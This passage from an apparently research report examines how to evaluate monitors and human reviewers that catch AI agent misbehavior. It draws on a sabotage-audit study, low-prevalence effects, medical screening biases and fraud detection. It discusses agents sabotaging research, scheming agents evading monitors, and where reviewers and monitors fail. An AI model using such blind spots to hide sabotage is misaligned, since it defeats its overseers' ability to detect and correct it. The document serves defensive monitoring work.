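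Auditors were even worse at finding out what was wrong. The researcher had planted 33 flaws, and Shenoy and colleagues count a flaw as fully identified if the auditor's proposed fix would have resolved it. Auditors fully identified the flaw in 17% of 155 chances and missed it completely in 74%. For 16 of the 33 flaws, no auditor found even part of the problem. A reviewer who suspects sabotage but can't point to it may have trouble persuading anyone to stop a project.

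The 1.6% figure depends on how the test was set up, so it shouldn't be treated as a forecast. The organizers told the auditors that each record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged, and people who expected 1% would probably flag fewer records, both sabotaged and honest. One person produced all the sabotage, knew the honest result beforehand and had no limit on thinking time. Other saboteurs might be easier or harder to catch. Research is also especially hard to audit because honest experiments contain mistakes and bad choices too. A case where an agent deleted someone else's files is much easier to judge.

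Still, the study shows how little inaccurate reviewers can add to a monitor. In the earlier example of review costs, the monitor at the strict threshold flags 105 transcripts in a million, 5 of which are bad. Reviewers with the auditors' error rates at the 50% threshold would escalate about 3 of the 5 bad transcripts and 35 of the 100 benign ones. Precision would rise from 4.8% to about 7%, but the reviewers would miss about two of the ten bad transcripts, in addition to the five the monitor missed.

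### AI auditors and second opinions

Nine language models audited the same records but weren't given Opus 4.8's audits and couldn't run experiments. These are the results for the two with the highest AUROCs. The identification score is an average over all 33 flaws, with half credit for a partial diagnosis.

| Auditor | AUROC | Identification score |
|---|---|---|
| People, with AI assistance | 0.59 | 21.9% |
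| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 32.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 37.1% |

The models were probably better at identifying flaws, but the 95% intervals for their lead over people include zero on both measures. People and models also worked under somewhat different conditions. People had more tools, but they could only use AI agents released before a cutoff, and both of these models came out after it. The researchers had also refined the models' prompts on four of the ten experiments. With those four excluded, the models still led, and the human AUROC fell to 0.51.

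People added little to the AI audits they received, which is more worrying for any plan that has a person review a monitor's output. On the 17 flaws that mattered most to the conclusions, Opus 4.8's audits alone scored 27.9%, and the people who had those audits scored 25.2%. People found some things that Opus missed, so they must also have discarded or overlooked some of its correct diagnoses.

Combining several opinions looks more promising. Taking the better of two human audits for each flaw raised the identification score from 21.9% to 33.9%, and combining all three to six audits of a record raised it to 47.0%. Three 30-minute audits also found more flaws than a single 90-minute audit. These figures assume that someone can tell the correct diagnosis from the wrong ones, and the auditors' own confidence was little help with that. A company could use language models for some of the extra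 opinions, but it would then have to trust them or design the process so that a bad auditor can't do much damage.

### Why people miss rare cases

The auditors knew that about half the records were bad. Bad cases are usually much rarer among real flags, and research on visual search suggests that this alone makes people miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when targets appeared on 50% of trials, and 30% when they appeared on 1%, according to a later paper, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

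The effect also seems to occur among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. This raised the share of cancers in the workload only from about 0.3% to 1%. Later, six of the fourteen radiologists read all 100 in a single session, knowing it was a study.

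| Setting | Share with cancer | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Study session | 50% | 12% | 27% |

All six radiologists in the study session found 7 of the 15 cancers that the service had missed, so those 7 were visible. The study's main weakness is that the two settings differed in more than how common cancer was. Evans and colleagues point out that a cleaner experiment is close to impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer. They doubt that motivation explains the result, since people should try harder when they think the patient is real. With only 50 cancers, the service's 30% miss rate has a 95% interval of about 19% to 44%.

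One explanation is that when targets are rare, people see the same signs but demand more evidence before reporting a target. This moves them along their ROC curve toward fewer false alarms and more misses. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift of this kind, but no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from everything else.

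This explanation doesn't fully account for the mammography result. Under the standard model of such decisions, a fall in false alarms from 27% to 20% should have raised misses from 12% to about 17%, but the miss rate was 30%. The radiologists may also have become worse at spotting the cancers, or the difference in settings may have mattered. Chance could explain part of the gap too, because the false alarm rates are uncertain.

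The average effect in the literature may be too large. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which can happen when journals prefer striking results, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had enough data to include. Most of the experiments included targets in 2% to 5% of trials, so they provide little evidence about rates far below 1%.

The limited evidence on very rare targets suggests that people miss most of them. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Their success seemed to depend on how often each particular item appeared, so a reviewer who regularly sees agents cut corners might still miss sabotage, even when a fair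 share of all flags are justified.

Reviewers see only flagged transcripts, so the share of bad transcripts they encounter is the monitor's precision. A monitor with many false alarms may therefore both give reviewers more to read and make them worse at spotting the bad transcripts. The earlier cost example ignored the second effect. In that example, the loose threshold caught 9 bad transcripts and the strict one caught 5, and the loose one cost $198,000 more. Suppose, using invented miss rates, that reviewers miss 20% of the bad transcripts flagged at the strict threshold, where about 5% of flags are right, and 50% at the loose one, where 0.09% are right. Reviewers then catch 4 with the strict threshold and an average of 4.5 with the loose one, so each additional catch costs about $400,000 instead of $50,000.

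### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop examining alerts properly after too many false ones. It's related to the low-prevalence effect, but that effect appears within short laboratory sessions, whereas fatigue depends on how many alerts people have handled and for how long. Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests, which may partly reflect alert fatigue, though most of those requests are probably harmless.

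Boredom may explain why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's attention drifted as they searched for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If that holds for people reviewing flagged cases, shorter shifts might help more than telling them to accept weaker evidence of misbehavior.

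Several obvious ways to reduce misses in visual search have had disappointing results. Showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not help, and making them wait before answering did not help in difficult searches. Adding a second reader has had mixed results, partly because two people tend to miss the same targets. The gains from combining sabotage audits suggest that second readers may be more useful for long records, which have many more places to look.

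### Seeded cases

A company can measure its reviewers' recall by inserting known bad cases into their ordinary queue. Airports have done this for years. Threat image projection software adds a prerecorded X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener responds to it, the system reveals that the threat was fictional.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that airports record the share of fictional threats each screener detects. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. Screeners at the airport in the study detected 88% of the fictional threats.

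The airport knows how many threats it inserted, so it can count the misses, which it can't do from ordinary records. Without seeded cases, a bad transcript that a reviewer wrongly dismisses looks like another false alarm. Seeding also tests reviewers under normal working conditions, but a useful estimate requires a fair number of seeded transcripts. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, the 95% interval for their recall is about 67% to 89%, and figures for individual reviewers will be much less precise.

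Someone also has to stop a seeded case from causing a real response. Evans and colleagues told radiologists that a case was a test only when they tried to file a final report of an abnormality. Similarly, a company could tell reviewers when they try to escalate a seeded case, after recording their decision.

#### Whether seeds keep reviewers alert

Seeds make bad cases more common, so they might also counteract the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which students looked for rare letters in a display, with extra trials containing known targets scattered among the real ones. With the extra trials, students found more of the real targets and raised no more false alarms. In one experiment, detection of the letter that appeared most often in the extra trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%.

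However, when people were looking for either a T or an O and all the extra trials contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking showed that the extra trials drew people's gaze toward shapes resembling the letter used in those trials. If reviewers behave similarly, seeding a queue only with examples of data theft might help them notice data theft but not other sabotage. Becker and colleagues leave open whether more varied seeds would help people spot a whole category of targets, such as weapons.

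Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a less favorable result with simulated tumors. They compared the usual practice of having two people read every image with having one person read each image and spend the time saved on seeded ones. Seeding raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, and the experiments gave no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling images with targets from those without. The experiments were small, with 14 initial readers in each, but Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial.

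Even if seeds help, a noisy monitor would need many of them. With the strict threshold above, adding 20 seeds to the 105 flags would make a fifth of the queue bad. With the loose threshold, it would take about 2,500 seeds on top of 10,009 flags to reach the same share, so improving the monitor would probably be better.

The right number of planted cases also depends on whether the goal is to measure reviewers or to keep them alert. Evans and colleagues added cases slowly to avoid changing the radiologists' behavior. An airport that inserts threats often is measuring how screeners perform when threats are frequent. That is fine as long as it keeps inserting them at the same rate.

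#### When reviewers can recognize the seeds

Seeds measure recall on real cases only if reviewers can't tell the two apart. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images containing fictional threats. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, they found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects in the bag, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, as when a gun was on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images of loose items in trays and 8% of the images of bags.

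If screeners caught every one of those 34% because it looked fake, an overall detection rate of 88% would mean that they caught only about 82% of the realistic images and missed 18%, rather than 12%. This is an illustration, because the study did not measure how often screeners recognized fakes while working. Worse, screeners might learn to look for signs of fakery, which would improve their scores while making them less likely to notice a real bomb.

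Seeded transcripts could easily have the same fault. They may come from a different model, involve unusual tasks or mention people who don't work at the company. An evaluator can check by asking a few reviewers to pick out the seeds from a mixture of seeds and real flags, or by training a word-count classifier to do it. If either does much better than chance, the seeds need more work before anyone relies on the detection rate. Reviewers should also see only seeds that have made it through the monitor and the filter. Otherwise the seeds may include cases that would never have reached a reviewer, and the reviewers' detection rate shouldn't be multiplied by the earlier stages' rates to estimate how much the whole pipeline catches.

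### From images to transcripts

The low-prevalence effect will probably occur in some form when people review transcripts, since it appears in both novices and professionals and across many kinds of image. Its size is much harder to predict. A person searching images makes hundreds of quick decisions, while a reviewer may spend an hour on one transcript. Reviewers may also get a summary that points to the suspicious step, which should reduce misses caused by never looking in the right place. But if the summary points to the wrong step, they may look no further.

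Even the direction of the shift is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift toward strictness was larger in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead widened the category as examples became rarer. Deciding whether an agent's behavior counts as reckless or deceptive is closer to classification than to finding a letter on a screen. Reviewers might therefore start to escalate trivial cases if they seldom learn whether they were right, or to dismiss real misbehavior if they hear about every false alarm.

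An experiment could settle this by giving reviewers the same bad transcripts in two queues, one where half the flags are right and one where 2% are. It would need about 80 bad transcripts in each queue to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in mammography. The second queue would then contain about 4,000 transcripts, which would take more than 600 hours to read at ten minutes each. That is a lot of reading for a laboratory study, but a company with a working review team already has most of the second queue and would only need to add the bad transcripts.

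## What medical screening and fraud detection learned about the same errors

For decades, doctors have screened healthy people for cancers that few of them have, and banks have searched millions of card payments for a small number of frauds. Researchers in both fields have measured how badly a careless evaluation can mislead. Much of what they learned applies directly to monitors, but some of their methods need many confirmed cases, which AI companies don't have for sabotage.

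### Clear cases and healthy controls

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after an optimistic start. One of the two main problems they identified was that studies included too narrow a range of people. If a study compares only obviously ill patients with perfectly healthy people, a test will look better than it does on the people doctors are unsure about. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "spectrum effect", because a test's performance naturally varies between groups of people.

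They give the example of a pregnancy test tried out at an antenatal clinic. Nearly everyone there is either definitely pregnant or accompanying someone who is, so the trial includes few difficult cases. In the wider community, some women are in the first weeks of pregnancy and are harder to classify.

A second hypothetical example shows how much the choice of subjects can matter. One study of a test for bacterial infection takes its patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and its controls from the orthopedic clinic. Another study takes everyone from the general population, where 10% have an infection.

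| | Separate clinics | General population |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 97% | 72% |
| False positive rate | 3% | 8% |
| Precision at a 10% base rate | 78% | 50% |

A doctor who read only the hospital study and correctly adjusted for the base rate would expect 78% of positive results to be right, but only half are. An evaluator who measures a monitor's error rates on blatant constructed cases and puts them into Bayes' theorem can overestimate the share of correct flags in the same way.

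*Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer et al., 1999) measured this error across 218 published evaluations of medical tests. It compared their diagnostic odds ratios, the odds that a test flags someone with the disease divided by the odds that it flags someone without it. Studies that recruited sick people and a separate control group reported odds ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of ordinary patients (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5).

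If a monitor has a measured recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, its measured odds of flagging a bad transcript are 9 to 1. If the odds ratio is three times too high and all of the error is in recall, the true odds are 3 to 1, which is a recall of 75%. If all of the error is in the false positive rate, the true rate is about 2.9%.

The inflation may be larger when the cases are severe and the controls healthy. Holtman, Berger and colleagues cite an average factor of about five in *Practical recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low prevalence situations*. But that estimate is very uncertain, because it comes from only five studies and has a 95% interval of 0.6 to 37. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found consistent evidence that separate sampling affects accuracy. The biases it examined generally affected recall more than the false positive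 rate.

Most test sets for monitors have the design that Lijmer and colleagues warned about, because evaluators collect the bad and benign transcripts separately. An easy benign transcript, such as one in which an agent corrects an essay's grammar, corresponds to a healthy control. A harder control would be a transcript in which an agent deletes a database because its user asked it to. Holtman and colleagues note that choosing only controls with similar symptoms can also make a test look worse than it is, so a test set of only alarming but authorized actions would not give a realistic false positive rate either.

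Nobody should correct monitor results by the same factor of three, because severe disease is usually easier to detect than mild disease, but serious misbehavior by an AI agent may not be easier to detect than minor misbehavior. An agent that carelessly deletes a database leaves an obvious trace, while one that deliberately weakens a security check has a reason to make the change look ordinary. The medical evidence shows that separate sampling can distort accuracy by a large factor, but it doesn't show whether separate sampling will overstate or understate recall for a particular kind of sabotage.

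Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues think separate sampling can still help in the early investigation of a test, as long as a later full evaluation resembles ordinary practice (*Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, 2005). Holtman and colleagues add that poor results at the early stage can justify abandoning a test. The same applies to monitors if the constructed cases are easier than natural ones. A monitor that misses agents openly announcing their sabotage probably isn't worth developing further. Missing one command inserted into a very long transcript is a weaker reason to reject a monitor, since such cases may be harder than natural ones.

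### Checking only the people who test positive

Men usually have a prostate biopsy only if a blood test gives an abnormal result, so doctors seldom find out how many cancers the blood test missed. The same verification bias arises when reviewers read only flagged transcripts. In 1983 Begg and Greenes published a correction for this bias that works if researchers check at least some of the people who test negative.

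Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate the correction with an invented screening program of 500 people:

| Scan result | Biopsy found cancer | Biopsy found no cancer | No biopsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Normal | 5 | 35 | 360 | 400 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent recall of 91%. But 75 of the 100 people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with only 40 of the 400 with normal scans. The correction assumes that people without a biopsy had cancer as often as people with the same scan result who had one. That gives 100 × 50/75, or about 67, cancers among the abnormal scans and 400 × 5/40, or 50, among the normal ones. Recall is therefore about 67/117, or 57%. The correction also lowers the false positive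 rate, from 42% to 9%.

For a monitor, the formula is

recall = F × f / (F × f + U × u)

where F is the number of flagged transcripts, f is the share of checked flagged transcripts that are bad, and U and u are the same quantities for unflagged transcripts.

The corrected recall depends heavily on u, which evaluators usually have to estimate from very few bad transcripts. In the example above, biopsies found two cancers among the 40 people with normal scans, giving a corrected recall of 77%. Finding only one would have raised it to 87%, and finding none would have raised it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100% because it found no missed cases. Finding just one would have reduced the figure to 70%.

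They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the disease and researchers checked 10% of the participants. The true AUROC was 0.75, but 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86. Resampling the data to get a confidence interval does not solve the problem, because if a sample contains no missed cases, neither will any resample of it.

Sabotage would be far rarer than disease in those simulations. Take the earlier example of 20 million transcripts, in which the monitor flags 1,000 and reviewers find that 200 are bad. Suppose the company also checks 10,000 unflagged transcripts at random:

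| Bad transcripts in the random sample | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | About 2,000 | 9% |
| 2 | About 4,000 | 5% |

If the monitor had missed 200, its true recall would be 50%, but no sample would give an estimate near that. About 90% of the time, the sample would contain none of the 200, and the company would calculate a recall of 100%. Most of the rest of the time, it would calculate 9%.

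The correction also assumes that only the test result affects who gets checked. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2011) that researchers can't test this assumption with the data they have. It would clearly be false if the company checked the unflagged transcripts that employees reported after noticing damage. If 8 of 10 such reports turned out to be justified, the formula would treat 80% of all unflagged transcripts as bad. The company has to choose its unflagged sample at random and keep employees' reports separate.

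#### Two standards of proof

Sometimes researchers do check everyone, but in different ways. de Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple test for elbow fractures. Most patients who failed the test had an X-ray, while most who passed got a telephone call a week or so later. The study combined the results as if both methods would find the same fractures. When de Groot and colleagues estimated what X-rays would have shown for everyone, the chance that a patient who passed the test had no fracture fell below the 97% that doctors wanted. Lijmer and colleagues found that odds ratios were 2.2 times as high in studies that used different checks for positive and negative results as in studies that used the same check for both.

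An AI company does something similar if people spend an hour reading each flagged transcript and a cheap language model checks the rest. It should use the same procedure on a sample of both flagged and unflagged transcripts, or report the two sets of results separately. It should also hide the monitor's verdict from the people who label the transcripts. The other main problem Ransohoff and Feinstein identified was that doctors sometimes made the final diagnosis knowing the test result. In Lijmer and colleagues' data, studies that allowed this had odds ratios 1.3 times as high as those that didn't, though the 95% interval starts at 1.0. The effect could be larger for transcripts, because a monitor's explanation can more easily sway a reviewer who is deciding whether an action was deceptive or just careless.

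#### Comparing two tests

Choosing between two monitors is easier than measuring either one's recall. Holtman and colleagues describe a design in which everyone takes both tests and researchers check only the people who test positive on at least one. The ratio of the tests' recalls is still valid, because each recall is the number of cases that test caught divided by the same unknown total number of cases, which cancels out.

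Suppose two monitors read the same million transcripts and reviewers check everything that either one flags. The numbers are invented:

| | Monitor G | Monitor H |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 120 | 300 |
| Bad transcripts caught | 12 | 15 |
| False alarms | 108 | 285 |

Monitor H has 1.25 times the recall of Monitor G, however many bad transcripts both have missed. It also raises 59 more false alarms for each extra catch. If the monitors together found 16 different bad transcripts and missed no others, G's recall would be 75% and H's would be 94%. If they both missed another 16, the figures would be 38% and 47%. A company could use this design whenever it updates a monitor, by running the old and new versions side by side for a while. With so few bad transcripts, though, the ratio would be imprecise.

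### Reporting standards and health outcomes

Medical researchers have turned many of these lessons into checklists. STARD, last revised in 2015, lists what a study of a diagnostic test should report. EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting checklist* has 30 numbered items, several of which have an obvious counterpart for monitors:

| What STARD requires authors to report | Counterpart for a monitor |
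|---|---|
| Whether patients were a consecutive, random or convenience series | How the evaluator selected transcripts |
| How severe the disease was in those who had it | The mix of blatant, subtle, minor and serious misbehavior |
| What other conditions the people without the disease had | What the benign transcripts contain, including other kinds of misbehavior |
| Whether researchers set the cut-off in advance | Whether the evaluator chose the threshold before seeing the results |
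| How researchers handled missing and unclear results | What happened to failed runs, unusable scores and doubtful labels |
| A table of test results against true diagnoses | The counts in all four cells |

These details can change a conclusion. For example, METR's monitors did worse when the benign set included transcripts with other kinds of misbehavior. Storf and colleagues dropped about half of their malicious-task runs because the agent did not complete the task. Readers can account for both choices only because the researchers reported them.

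STARD-AI, an extension for diagnostic tests that use artificial intelligence, has 18 new or modified items (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). Its checklist includes an item on whether the data reflect how the condition is distributed among the people who will take the test. A monitor's test set in which half the transcripts are sabotage does not reflect how common sabotage is among the transcripts the monitor will check in use.

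A study can follow STARD perfectly and still have a poor design. Reviewers use a separate tool, QUADAS, to judge whether a study's results are biased and whether they apply to the reviewers' question. The latest version, QUADAS-3, came out in February 2026 (University of Bristol, 2026). Reviewers first define the ideal trial for their question, then check each study for bias in four areas: the participants, the test, the definition of the target condition, and the analysis.

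An ideal trial of a monitor might have people label every transcript from several months of a deployment without seeing the monitor's scores. This would be too expensive for rare sabotage, but describing the ideal trial is still useful because each difference between it and the real trial is a possible source of error.

#### When accuracy is not enough

*Screening tests* (Newman and Kohn, 2019) explains that doctors usually give diagnostic tests to sick people but screening tests to healthy people, who are unlikely to have the disease. False positives and the harms of treatment therefore matter more in screening. Even a correct result may not help the patient. A scan can detect a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused symptoms, and the patient then has unnecessary surgery. Or it can find a cancer earlier without making treatment any more effective, so the patient only knows about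 it for longer. Researchers therefore measure the test's accuracy and also compare deaths among people offered screening with deaths among people not offered it.

A monitor can also be accurate without preventing much harm. An ordinary code review might have caught a faulty change the monitor flagged, or the alert might arrive after data has left the company. To measure the benefit, a company could randomly assign sessions to run with or without a blocking monitor and count the harmful actions in each group. If 1 session in 1,000 normally caused harm and the monitor halved that rate, the company would need about 47,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the normal rate were 1 in 100,000, it would need about 4.7 million sessions in each group.

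A large company might have enough sessions even for the second version. But the harm would be difficult to count, because the company would have to measure it without relying on the monitor. Employees will probably notice deleted files, but they may never find a hidden backdoor. The trial would therefore work much better for careless actions than for sabotage. The company would also have to be willing to leave some sessions unprotected.

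### Scoring only the alerts that investigators can check

Fraud researchers often use a public dataset of 284,807 card payments, of which 492 are frauds. A rule that never flags anything is 99.83% accurate on it, so accuracy is useless here too. Some researchers switched to AUROC, but Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, object that it doesn't account for how few alerts a bank can check each day.

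Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe a real fraud detection system that resembles AI monitoring. Simple rules block the most obvious frauds immediately. Other rules and a trained classifier then score the payments that went through, and investigators call the owners of the cards with the most suspicious payments. Investigators may start to ignore alerts when too many are false, so Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measure precision among the k highest-scoring alerts, where k is the number that investigators can check in a day.

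Some fraud detection researchers count cards rather than payments, since an investigator who calls a customer checks all of that customer's recent payments. Five alerts about one stolen card therefore count as one success. Evaluations of AI monitors could similarly count runs, or even groups of related runs, instead of individual actions. Otherwise a monitor could get a high score by flagging every step of one obvious incident.

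Precision among the top alerts understates how well a detector works when there are fewer bad cases than reviewers have time to check. If investigators can check 100 cards a day and only 5 are fraudulent, even a perfect detector has a precision of 5%. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the highest precision possible that day. A detector that puts 4 of the 5 fraudulent cards in its top 100 has a precision of 4%, so its corrected score is 4%/5%, or 80%, which is the same as its recall among the alerts that people can check.

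So the corrected score depends on the total number of fraudulent cards, including those the detector missed. Banks eventually find out about most of them. AI companies can calculate plain precision among the top alerts from real traffic, but for the corrected score they need test sets or inserted cases where they know the total.

#### Weighting alerts by what is at stake

*A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) notes that one missed fraud can cost a customer their entire balance, while false alarms take up investigators' time and annoy customers. Researchers have therefore built detectors that take these costs into account. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues criticize both cost-based measures and AUROC for ignoring the limit on alerts. But a bank can stay within that limit and still use costs to choose which alerts to include. A payment of $10 with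 a 90% chance of being fraud has an expected loss of $9, while a payment of $5,000 with a 20% chance has an expected loss of $1,000, so it makes sense to check the larger one first.

A company could similarly move a flag up the queue if the agent had access to passwords or live systems. Net benefit weighs the harm from misses against the harm from false alarms, which is harder to do for monitors than for banks because sabotage has no known dollar amount, as a card payment does. Rough severity grades may be the best available substitute, and evaluators should check whether changing the grades changes which monitor ranks highest.

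### Labels that arrive late or never

A bank can take days to learn which payments were fraudulent. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay in a real system. The bank had blocked only 1% of the stolen cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. Testing a detector on yesterday's payments would therefore leave out most of yesterday's frauds.

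The labels that arrive quickly are also unrepresentative, because they come mostly from alerts that investigators checked. For all other payments, according to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, the bank waits for customers to complain and labels a payment genuine if nobody has disputed it after a set time, such as a month.

This default is reasonable for payments, since many customers read their statements and want their money back. It is much less reasonable for transcripts. The earliest of Anthropic's known incidents went unnoticed for about seven months, so a one-month rule would have labeled it benign, and deliberate sabotage might never produce a complaint.

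Wrong default labels can also carry over into the next monitor. If developers train it on missed sabotage labeled benign, it may learn to ignore similar cases. When they test it on labels from the same source, any of this mislabeled sabotage it catches will count as a false alarm, so a monitor that repeats the old one's mistakes could score better than one that corrects them.

One precaution is to keep the two sources of labels separate. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015), Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one classifier on investigators' verdicts and another on the labels that arrived later, then combined their scores. On two real datasets, this gave substantially better precision among the alerts than pooling all the labels. They think the classifier trained on verdicts reacted faster when fraud patterns changed. Evaluators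 of monitors could likewise report separate results for transcripts that people have read and for transcripts that nobody has complained about.

In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) try to estimate a classifier's performance before the labels arrive. They count each unlabeled case as partly positive and partly negative, using the classifier's own probabilities. This recovered the true recall in some tests on real data, but it only partly corrected precision and the false positive rate.

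The method's estimates are only as accurate as the classifier's probabilities, which is a serious limitation when misbehavior is very rare. If a monitor gives a million unflagged transcripts an average probability of 0.001%, the method will estimate 10 missed cases, but at an average of 0.01% it will estimate 100. Nobody has enough confirmed cases of sabotage to tell which average is right.

Prati and de Faria also recommend reporting no recall for a week with no confirmed frauds, because recall is then zero divided by zero, which some software records as 0% and some as 100%. A company with no confirmed sabotage in a month should likewise leave that month's recall blank and avoid describing the record as perfect.

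### Patterns that change

Customers' habits change over time, and fraudsters invent new methods. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) warns that a detector does much worse than expected if its developers never update it. Splitting old and new cases at random between training and testing can hide this decline, because the detector trains on examples from the same period as the test.

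TESSERACT, which Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues published in 2019, is a framework for testing detectors of malicious Android apps. It requires every training example to be older than every test example. Suppose a new family of malware appears in March. If a random split puts half of that family's apps in the training data, the detector will probably catch the other half, even though it would have had none to learn from in March.

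TESSERACT also requires the test to include malicious and harmless apps in realistic proportions and to draw both from the same period. If the periods differed, a detector could separate the apps by signs of age. The METR dataset described earlier has a similar fault, because the prompted misbehavior comes from an older Claude model than most of the human-reviewed benign transcripts.

To test a monitor in time order, an evaluator freezes its prompt, weights and threshold, then tests it on agents released afterwards. If the monitor is built on a language model, the evaluator should also check when that model's training data ends, because a model trained after a test set appeared online may have seen the transcripts and labels. Testing the monitor on a series of later agents could show how its recall changes with age, which would help a company decide how often to retest it.

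These mistakes are common even among specialists. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. The most common were unrepresentative samples and the use of information that would not have been available in practice. Their list also includes wrong labels, accidental shortcuts, missing baselines, neglect of the base rate and laboratory-only tests, all of which can affect evaluations of monitors. A pitfall makes the size of a paper's reported result hard to trust, even if the conclusion is true.

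### Where the comparisons break down

Fraudsters change their methods when a bank improves its detector, whereas a tumor doesn't change because a hospital buys a better scanner. AI agents could resemble either. An agent that deletes the wrong files by mistake isn't trying to hide anything, so a monitor's past recall on such mistakes should be a reasonable guide to its future recall while the agents and their tasks stay similar. A scheming agent might try to avoid detection. Developers could unintentionally create the same problem by training a model to trigger fewer alarms, since this would reward undetected misbehavior as well as good behavior.

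Medical methods therefore fit accidents better, and fraud detection is the closer comparison for sabotage. But even fraud is an easier case, because when fraudsters switch to a new method, customers start disputing payments and the bank can see that its detector is failing. If agents began to sabotage work in a way that a monitor missed, the number of alerts might not change.

Patients and fraudsters also differ from one another more than copies of an AI model do. A company may run the same model in millions of sessions, and a monitor that misses a type of misbehavior in one session will probably miss it in the others. Confidence intervals that assume independent cases are therefore too narrow. Suppose an evaluator has 100 sabotage transcripts, 20 from each of five models, and the monitor's results on transcripts from the same model have a correlation of 0.2. The 100 transcripts then provide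 only about as much information as 21 independent ones. Adding transcripts from new models would help much more than adding transcripts from the same five.

The number of confirmed cases is an even bigger difference. With the 492 frauds in the public dataset, a measured recall of 80% has a 95% interval of about 76% to 83%. Medical researchers can also collect enough cases for many diseases, though this gets expensive even when 1 person in 100 has the disease. Holtman and colleagues calculate that a study of inflammatory bowel disease in children would need 6,146 participants to find 61 cases, enough to measure a recall of 80% to within 10 percentage points.

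If 1 transcript in 100,000 were sabotage, finding 61 cases this way would mean labeling about 6.1 million transcripts. At ten minutes each, that would take roughly a million hours, and reviewers might still miss some of the sabotage. The medical approach looks much more practical for overeager actions. If they occurred in 1 session in 1,000, a company would need to label about 61,000 transcripts, which would take around five people a year (about 10,000 hours).

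## A sampling and reporting plan for a monitor evaluation

No single source sets out a complete plan for evaluating a misbehavior monitor, so the plan below combines methods from software testing, legal document review and medicine with the evidence on monitors so far. Nobody has tried it as a whole.

This section illustrates each step with a hypothetical company whose coding agents complete a million runs a year. One full-time reviewer can read 10,000 flagged transcripts a year, at ten minutes each. The company doesn't know its base rate of misbehavior but thinks it is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 runs.

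### Define the harm and the unit

Red teams, which deliberately try to make a system fail, often report the share of their attempts that succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that researchers often don't define what this rate is meant to estimate. They want evaluators to state what counts as success, which goals the attempts cover and in what proportions, and the conditions under which the attempts take place. Evaluators need to state the same three things when they report a monitor's recall.

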